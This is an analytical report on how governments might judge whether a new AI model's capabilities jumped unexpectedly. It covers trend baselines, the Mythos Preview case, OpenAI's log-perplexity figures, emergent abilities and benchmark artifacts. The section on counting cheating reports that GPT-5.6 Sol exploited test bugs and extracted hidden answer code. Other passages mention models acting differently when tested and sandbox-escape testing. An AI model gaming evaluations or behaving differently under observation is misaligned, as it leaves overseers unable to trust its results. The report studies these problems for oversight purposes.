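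Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argues that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace would take about ten times as much help from the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is uncomfortably close to the twofold threshold.

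None of the four thresholds covers hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require it to do so. OpenAI's definition of Critical does cover hacking, and Mythos Preview might have met it, since Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. But outside testers found that an early version could not break out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, so a company could have argued either way about whether the model met the definition, as with Astra.

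### The verdicts side by side

| Baseline | Result | Unexpected? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own trend | 5.1 months ahead | Only just, if its margin matches Epoch AI's |
| Public trend in general ability | 1 to 2 months ahead | No |
| Public trend in hacking, May analysis | 0.75 months ahead | No |
| Public trend in hacking, June analysis | 7 months ahead | Yes |
| Anthropic's forecast | No predicted score given | Can't be calculated |
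| Opus 4.6 | Large gain on Firefox, moderate on CyberGym | No margin to judge by |
| What other states expected | Not public | Unknown |
| Expert panel | Almost 7 months early | Early, but below the year-end forecast |
| Fixed thresholds | No new crossing declared | Not applicable |

Two governments that had agreed to use the general index would have sent no notice about Mythos Preview. If they had agreed to use a hacking index, they could have sent one, but only if they had tests hard enough for the model on the day it appeared. Epoch AI published its estimate on 11 June, more than two months after the announcement. In this case, governments could have acted faster under a cruder rule that treats any decision to withhold a model because of its capabilities as grounds for a notice. Anthropic announced such a decision on 7 April.

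### Why Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend

The cause matters to other governments because it affects what they should expect next. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, each new model might be further ahead than the last, whereas a single large investment would produce a single jump.

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, but the contributions turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or to follow a human's plan. Anthropic concedes that its best evidence is the hardest to share, because it won't reveal what the advances were, though it gave some outside reviewers more detail.

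A second explanation is that Mythos Preview is simply a bigger model. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* favours this view because Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the old trend line. Anthropic conceded at its release that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). If a research advance could improve a model of any size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless its training was already too far along. Mythos Preview also costs four to five times as much per token (a short piece of text) as GPT-5.5. That is consistent with a larger model but doesn't prove it, since companies set prices for many reasons.

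Both explanations could be right, because researchers may have found a way to make a larger model worth training. Under either explanation, the jump would be a real gain in ability.

The choice of tests could instead exaggerate it. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of trend. Yet OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems, which suggests a model without luck or prior knowledge of the answers should score no more than about 84%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. Anthropic argues that memorised answers were not the main reason for the improvement, but *How good is Mythos?* finds that claim unlikely to be true for SWE-bench Verified.

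Faulty tests can't explain everything, though. Seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which was still far behind Mythos Preview at hacking. Opus 4.8 produced full attacks in 8.8% of the Firefox trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it averaged 5.5 of 16 possible points, compared with 9.9.

### What later models showed

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which scored 161.29 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic had by then revised its estimate for Mythos Preview to 158.91, a difference of 2.38 points. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, nine weeks of progress would add 2.35 points. Anthropic concluded that its trend had moved up once and then continued at the same slope, while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the original line.

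At 67.4 points a year, the rate behind the highest slope ratio, Mythos 5 would have scored about 170.5, well above its 95% range of 157.3 to 165.4. At 28.8 points a year, the rate behind the lowest ratio, it would have scored about 163.9, which is inside the range. Its actual score is therefore good evidence against a fourfold acceleration but doesn't rule out a doubling.

The slope-ratio method is also poorly suited to a jump of this kind. Its two lines have to meet at the break, so it can represent a sudden step only as a change of speed. An alternative is to add the step directly:

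expected score = a + b × t + s × J

J is 0 for models on the old line and 1 for Mythos models, and s is the size of the step. By this formula, with b at 13.6 and s at 5.8, Mythos Preview was five months ahead and Mythos 5 arrived on schedule. Fitting one straight line through all the record-setting models instead would give too steep a slope and too high a forecast for the next model.

Hacking results followed a similar pattern. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs on the security company Irregular's test of full attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its hacking tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Because the two lines of models still perform so differently, officials who use a company's trend as their baseline need to say which line they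 mean.

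## Whether specific abilities can be predicted at all

Officials assume that progress is predictable when they measure surprise against a trend line, a developer's forecast, a rival's estimate or an expert panel. General scores such as the ECI have been roughly predictable. But governments worry most about specific abilities, such as breaking into a hardened operating system, and a forecaster can be right about the general score and still have no idea when a specific ability will arrive.

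### What OpenAI published

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. In it, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI used to keep private. He argues that pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities and that later training and prompting mostly bring them out. On that view, log-perplexity is the best single guide to what a developer has built, even before anyone knows what the model can do.

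The table lists the figures with the abilities OpenAI associates with them. The entries for 0.76 and for 0.68 to 0.70 come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The second column converts each figure into the probability the model typically gives to the right next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
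|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reported) | 50% to 51% | New abilities, not yet known |

A chatbot and a model that can produce new mathematics differ by only about ten percentage points of typical probability. Nobody could have worked out the last column from the first. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more new abilities to appear at typical probabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

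The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Log-perplexity fell over these years while abilities grew, but any series that moved steadily in one direction would line up with a list of growing abilities. OpenAI also chose the abilities on the list after seeing them. People had forecast some of them by date, as the LEAP panel did for the Millennium problems, but Yudkowsky says that nobody had predicted where abilities would fall on OpenAI's scale.

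A forecast that could be proven wrong would name an ability, the level at which a model will gain it, and a margin of error. For example, OpenAI might predict that a model will solve half of Irregular's hardest hacking challenges at a log-perplexity of 0.72, give or take 0.03. If a model did so at 0.76, the surprise would be (0.76 − 0.72) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.3.

Forecasts of this kind would also distinguish two surprises that look the same when a forecast gives only a date. Suppose a company's best model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 on 1 January, and the company expects that to fall by 0.01 a month. It expects a certain ability to appear at 0.70, and therefore on 1 July, but the ability appears on 1 April. If log-perplexity has fallen only to the planned 0.73 by then, the company was wrong about how good a model had to be to have the ability. If log-perplexity has already reached 0.70, the company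 was right about the level, but pretraining progressed twice as fast as planned. Safeguards tied to particular log-perplexity levels would be too late in the first case but still sound in the second.

### A sevenfold change of speed

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted a two-piece line to the figures and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it. The ratio of the two slopes is 7.1, far above anything in the ECI's record. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

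However, a straight line fits the earlier period badly. At 0.022 a year, the total fall between GPT-3.5 and the break is 0.07 or 0.08, about the same as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The measure then changed little for nearly three years. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, fourteen months before GPT-5.5, so part of the fall in 2026 was only a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

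That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. The model that gw guesses was behind the Navier–Stokes proof came five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for a very large training run. gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but calls it the explanation to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

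OpenAI gives a similar account. According to Free Press Journal, the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years and AI systems may find them.

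Predicting when the next abilities will arrive depends heavily on what caused the faster rate. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the 2026 rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one. The fast rate should fade as OpenAI uses up its backlog if gw is right, but continue or increase if AI research is speeding itself up. Eight or nine months of data after a break in the trend aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

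The general index is little help either. At METR's faster rate, log-perplexity would have fallen by about 0.09 between the break and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, slightly more than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet Astra was only a month and a half ahead of the ECI's trend line. The reverse had happened earlier, when OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 with almost no change in log-perplexity but a very large gain in what its models could do, mostly from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

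### How far to trust the figures

OpenAI concedes that it measured log-perplexity on a small amount of text, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Chance alone is an unlikely culprit. Suppose the test had only 10,000 tokens, and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average would be

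1.5 ÷ √10,000 = 0.015

That is about eight months of progress at the old rate, so real change during the flat stretch could go unnoticed. But the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is ten times as large. The true error is bigger because tokens from the same file are not independent, but scoring every model on the same text cancels some of it.

A change of *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the series more. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary (the number of different tokens), and the published figures may not be adjusted for that. With a larger vocabulary, the same text is usually cut into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens and the model is equally good, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.91 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.01. An uncorrected change would make the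 models after GPT-4 look worse than they were, which could explain some of the flat stretch but not a steep fall two years later. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, which don't depend on the tokenizer.

The make-up of the training data is harder to correct for. OpenAI's test consists of code from its own codebase, and Ord objects that recent models train more heavily on code, so they could have improved at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) faced a more general form of this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they paired public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data collections from each of those years. They considered it obvious that loss on a fixed text can't rank models trained on different data, so they used ten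 fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results.

They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their training runs were tiny compared with a frontier developer's, so the balance may differ at full scale. If it doesn't, most progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which also make log-perplexity hard to compare between models. OpenAI's models since 2022 have surely not all been trained on the same data.

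Comparisons between companies are harder still. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warns that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. thezvi thinks this matters less at first, because the trend across a single company's models is informative by itself.

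### From log-perplexity to a general score

The best test of these objections uses models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model beneath each one, corrected for the tokenizer, on text published after all the models' training data ended. He then fitted

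ECI score = a − k × L + 6.9 × t

where L is the log-perplexity, t is the release date in years, and a and k are constants.

The two inputs accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores. The result changed little whether he measured log-perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts, which is a fair answer to the complaint about code. Measurements on single datasets agreed with one another less closely than measurements on mixtures, so relying on one codebase is still risky for a developer. The models are also smaller and more open than OpenAI's, and nobody has repeated the analysis on OpenAI's own series.

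The last term in the formula measures what post-training and other later improvements add. Two models with equally good pretraining, released a year apart, would differ by 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of their progress (6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%) came from outside pretraining. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that OpenAI's Pachocki sees in the measure, including that reasoning in written steps greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its log-perplexity.

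The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, which is easier to do when the sample runs from small models to enormous ones. The remaining errors have a standard deviation √0.1, or nearly a third, as large as that of the scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess, the formula would typically miss by 2.5 points and have a 90% margin of about 4 points, similar to the margins around a trend line. A real forecast would do worse, because Ivanov fitted the formula to the same models he judged it on.

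### From log-perplexity to one ability

Forecast errors on individual tests partly cancel in an index, which averages dozens of tests, but not in a forecast of one ability. The most careful public attempt to predict a single ability is still OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results, which was mostly accurate but had to leave out the hardest problems.

As with GPT-3's three-digit sums, a model can gain an ability without any visible change in its log-perplexity. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on the ability, and a new model raises its probability of getting those tokens right from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by

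ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.000045

At the 2026 rate, that equals two and a half hours of ordinary progress. A small test set could not detect it, but the model has changed completely for anyone who cares about that ability.

A forecaster could still hope that abilities arrive at regular levels, even if the levels have to be learned from experience. The date would then depend on how well the forecaster knew the level:

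margin in years = margin on the level ÷ yearly fall in log-perplexity

If the level is known to within 0.02, the margin of error on the date is about six and a half weeks at the 2026 rate and eleven months at the earlier rate. Fast progress therefore makes the date more precise but leaves less time to use the forecast. But nobody has shown that the level for any dangerous ability is known that precisely. The published pairings are single observations from one company, and they are too loosely worded to show exactly where "transformative" hacking began.

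Equal falls in loss may not bring equal gains in ability either. The scaling law includes a floor below which loss can't fall, and Mint reports that OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. The table shows what a fall of 0.08 means under two guesses about where the floor is.

| Assumed floor | Share of the removable error gone, 0.99 to 0.91 | Share gone, 0.76 to 0.68 |
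|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 50% |

If the floor is 0.30, the next step resembles the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but if the floor is 0.60, the next step removes half the remaining error. OpenAI's figures don't show which floor is closer to the truth, so even someone who trusts the historical pattern can't say whether to expect a moderate advance or an extraordinary one.

Better pretraining doesn't improve every ability at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed what thezvi calls a huge leap in pretraining since GPT-5.2. After using the model, thezvi judged it in *AI #197* to be more intelligent but worse in many practical ways, and kept working mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, and post-training may have caused the practical problems. Still, a forecaster who knew the model's exact log-perplexity and predicted a more useful assistant would have been wrong for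 this user.

### A limit that needs no list of dangers

If abilities can't be predicted one by one, governments could restrict the general quantity they seem to come from. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggests one milestone could be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. After reaching it, developers would set the next limit. He has not proposed a figure or a date for the first limit.

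Such a limit would cover even abilities nobody has thought of. For instance, OpenAI's danger thresholds have no level for persuasion, but a model held at 0.76 would not gain any new persuasive skill that might come with 0.70. The measure also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. For that reason, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers it to a limit on computing power, though he isn't sure it is the right measure for slowing development.

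Ivanov's results suggest that if pretraining stood still while post-training continued at its present pace, progress would run at about 52% of its usual speed (range 35% to 75%). If a danger threshold were 10 ECI points away and scores were rising by 15 points a year, a limit that stopped pretraining from improving might therefore extend the warning time from 8 months to about 15 (range 11 to 23). Developers under such a limit would presumably spend more on post-training, so the shorter warning times seem more likely. Ivanov is also unsure that his results apply to closed models under a limit.

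Companies could also evade the limit. Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its log-perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. To fool an inspector, a company would need a subtler method, such as excluding the kind of text used in the test from its training data. An inspector could make that harder by choosing new text from several fields for each test.

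### Abilities nobody was tracking

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before getting results. Free Press Journal reports that after an upgrade to the model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. The company had not predicted when this would happen, but it recognised the change at once because it was already giving its models these problems.

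Governments and developers could do the same in other fields by keeping a collection of tasks that every current model fails and running each new model on all of them. Even an incomplete collection would be useful. Suppose a new model gains ten abilities that no earlier model had, and the collection has a one in five chance of covering each. It will catch two on average, and if the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One unexpected success would be a reason to search more widely for others.

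Log-perplexity could help a developer decide when to run that search, though not what to look for. The developer might promise to let specialists investigate however they like each time its best model's log-perplexity falls by 0.02. At the 2026 rate, that would mean an investigation about every six or seven weeks, and four as log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.68.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Test-writers know some fields far better than others, and mathematics is unusually easy to cover because it has famous open problems and computers can check the answers. If a model's new abilities all fall in a field where nobody has written tests, such as an obscure kind of industrial control system, the collection will miss them all, and the specialists will find them only if one happens to look there.

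## When the jump is in the measurement

Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly look far more predictable when researchers score the same answers by a different rule. In other cases, a score jumped because the test had too few hard tasks or because someone changed the analysis. A government that sends a warning over such a jump may alarm its rival about a model that improved at the usual pace.

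### All-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper collected dozens of examples in which models did no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design changes they had suggested, using about eight times as much training compute.

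In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for many of these jumps. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens and earns a mark only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

score = p^L

The same formula fits any task with L steps that must all succeed. The table applies it to a task with 20 steps.

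| Success rate per step | Average failures in 20 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the fourth, the model improves steadily, making one fewer mistake at each step. But its score rises from 1% to 36%, and about two-thirds of that rise comes in the last step.

A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. A model with a true score of 1% has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting every question wrong on a 50-question test. Forecasters may therefore see several scores of 0 followed by a 36.

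Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. When they added more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

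A forecaster can avoid this surprise by extrapolating the success rate per step, much as OpenAI did when it took the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates. But scoring only completed tasks may still be the right way to measure danger. If one failed step ends the attempt, a model with an 80% chance of success at each step would complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network less than once in 1,000 attempts, and a model with a 95% chance would complete it about once in five. Real agents can notice a failed step and try again, so the actual figures would differ. A company's staff care whether an attacker gets in, so the jump is real for them even if the success rate per step rose smoothly. Officials should therefore forecast from the success rate per step but judge the danger by how often the model completes the whole attack.

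### What researchers have argued since

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models were getting better at predicting the right answers before their scores improved. They thought the scoring method did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where a model picks a label and no answer is partly right.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, write that partial credit can mislead too. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 gets only one digit wrong, but misses the correct answer, 9724, by 7,000. They also cite tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, on which scores jumped even with partial credit.

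*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found similar evidence on the MMLU exam. It measured the probability that models gave to the right option, which can rise by any amount. That probability still began to improve only when log-perplexity on the study's training data fell below about 2.2. Accuracy then rose gradually, so a forecaster would have missed when the improvement began rather than a sudden jump.

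A jump may also depend partly on luck, because training begins from random numbers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested how much those numbers matter in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They reset the last layers of a small open-weight model 80 times, using different random numbers each time, and retrained each copy on the same mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero on MMLU because it never learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. Copies of a model three times the size were all in the upper group.

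On this account, the chance that a training run produces an ability rises smoothly with model size, but any one run either produces it or doesn't. Developers rarely train their largest model more than once, so a jump between two models could be partly luck. The new model would have the ability, but a rival who repeated the training might not get it. The experiments used small models, so nobody knows how often this happens in frontier models.

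Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of 5,755 models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. That doesn't rule out sharp transitions in single runs, since averaging over many models would blur them. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which of the reported jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

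### Too few hard tasks

METR's time horizons give partial protection against all-or-nothing scoring, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours of human work. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. To locate h, testers need both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. METR has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours.

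Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. If horizons double every 131 days, that range runs from five months of progress below the estimate to almost eleven months above it. Joel Becker of METR, who recalled the estimate as 14 and a half hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to 8 or 20 hours.

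Task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

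Easy tasks can also distort the result. In one exercise, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on those short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A model that only became more reliable could therefore seem to get worse on the 50% horizon, the measure that most people quote.

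When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A rule that called for a diplomatic warning at 32 hours would depend on figures that METR doesn't trust.

### How to count cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026) found that the model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, more often than any other public model the group had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

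METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs. The last column of the table compares each result with a trend that starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and doubles every 131 days. The trend gives an expected horizon of 16.6 hours on 26 June 2026, the date of METR's report.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% range | Position against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.4 months behind |
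| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9 months ahead |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 17 months ahead |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable, but it may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

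METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a sensible way to assess risk, but if officials cited the conclusion as proof that the model was on trend, their argument would be circular. Officials might also want to know about the cheating itself, since getting around a test's rules takes some of the same skills as hacking.

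### When the analysis changes

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the progress between them. Correcting this mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

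Comparing figures from before and after such a correction can mislead. Suppose METR had published a horizon of 10 hours for an old model, and the corrected value is 8 hours. If a new model then gets 10 hours under the corrected method, it seems no better than the old one, though its horizon is 25% longer. If the published figure had been too low instead, the comparison would create an apparent jump.

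Even without a mistake, analysts can reasonably choose different curves. The alternatives METR tried changed its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to two and a half months of progress. Most of them gave a lower estimate than the standard method.

### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Hidden tests check that each fix works and breaks nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, experts selected the benchmark's 500 problems from 1,699, with three engineers reviewing each one.

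Many faults still got through. OpenAI later examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct repairs, for example because they accept only one reading of an ambiguous request. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original human repairs, which suggests that the answers were in their training data.

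Faulty tests and leaked answers make each other worse. A faulty test may reject a good new repair but accept the original one, because the test's writers could see the original when they wrote it. A model that remembers the original repair then passes where a more capable model fails, and its score can jump past what a model could achieve without remembering answers.

Correcting a test can also cause a jump in scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, to fix errors in 42% of them (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If every error made its problem impossible to pass, a model that could solve all the sound problems would score 58% on the old version and 100% on the new one. Real errors rarely all have that effect, but scores from the two versions still don't belong on the same trend line.

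### Watching twenty tests at once

For an office that follows 20 independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

AI tests are rarely independent. They often share a scaffold, rely on the same programming skills or draw on the same leaked data. The table shows how this dependence changes the result if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of tests is equally correlated.

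| Correlation between tests | Chance of any false alarm | Average number of false alarms when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 20 |

When errors are correlated across tests, false alarms are less frequent but show up on several tests at once. Four or five tests that all show a jump may therefore reflect a single error, even though their agreement feels like strong confirmation. Officials should ask what the tests have in common before counting them as separate evidence.

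A simple safeguard is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If each of the 20 tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.125% (2.5% ÷ 20), the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2.5%, however correlated the tests are. This raises the threshold for each test from about two standard errors to about three, so the office would miss more real gains. If the tests are highly correlated, the threshold would also be higher than necessary.

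### How to tell an artifact from a gain

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, a claimed leap is more convincing if it persists when researchers change the scoring rule, the prompt or the part of the test they examine, and if they can find a mechanism for it inside the model. Governments will seldom be able to look for the mechanism, but they can do the other checks.

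The easiest check is to rescore the existing answers with partial credit. If the number of completed steps followed its usual trend while the number of completed tasks jumped, the model probably improved at its usual pace. Officials should still report the jump if the completed tasks are dangerous.

Testers can look for leaks by comparing a model's results on public tasks with its results on tasks they have kept secret. A large gap is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't prove a leak. On METR's secret tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, 40% lower than on the full set. METR traced almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 on the public tasks to a few problems about optimising AI programs. Anthropic said it had not trained on these problems, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar ones elsewhere. METR suspects the gap mainly reflects how much a handful of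 tasks can affect the result.

Rerunning an old model under the new test conditions shows how much of a gain came from the new model and how much from the conditions. Suppose an old model scored 40% last year and a new one scores 60% today. If the old model now gets 52% with the same tools and scoring as the new one, then 12 of the 20 points came from the changed conditions and 8 from the new model.

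Even with these checks, people can still choose the most convenient result afterwards, so parties that set limits in advance should also specify how to treat cheating. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that rule alone would have determined whether the result fell within the limits.

### When a test hides a jump

A test that has become too easy can hide gains. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Lee notes that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough for the differences to be noise.

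Very uncertain measurements can also hide progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. According to The Indian Express, some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a low score doesn't prove low ability.

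The formula for all-or-nothing tasks shows how large a hidden jump could be. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and its successor 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the gain is 0.9 points, which an official would probably dismiss as noise. On a 500-step job, the first model succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 61%.

Only long, difficult tasks would reveal that difference, and they are expensive to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. A government could easily afford that for a hundred tasks, but Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks to work on one task.

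## Dating an ability that is discovered only after release

Testers sometimes discover an ability months after a model's release, when they retest it with better tools or more computing power. An unchanged model can fail a hacking test in January and pass it in June. Officials then have no obvious date to compare with a forecast. If they have promised to warn another government promptly, it is also unclear when they should start counting.

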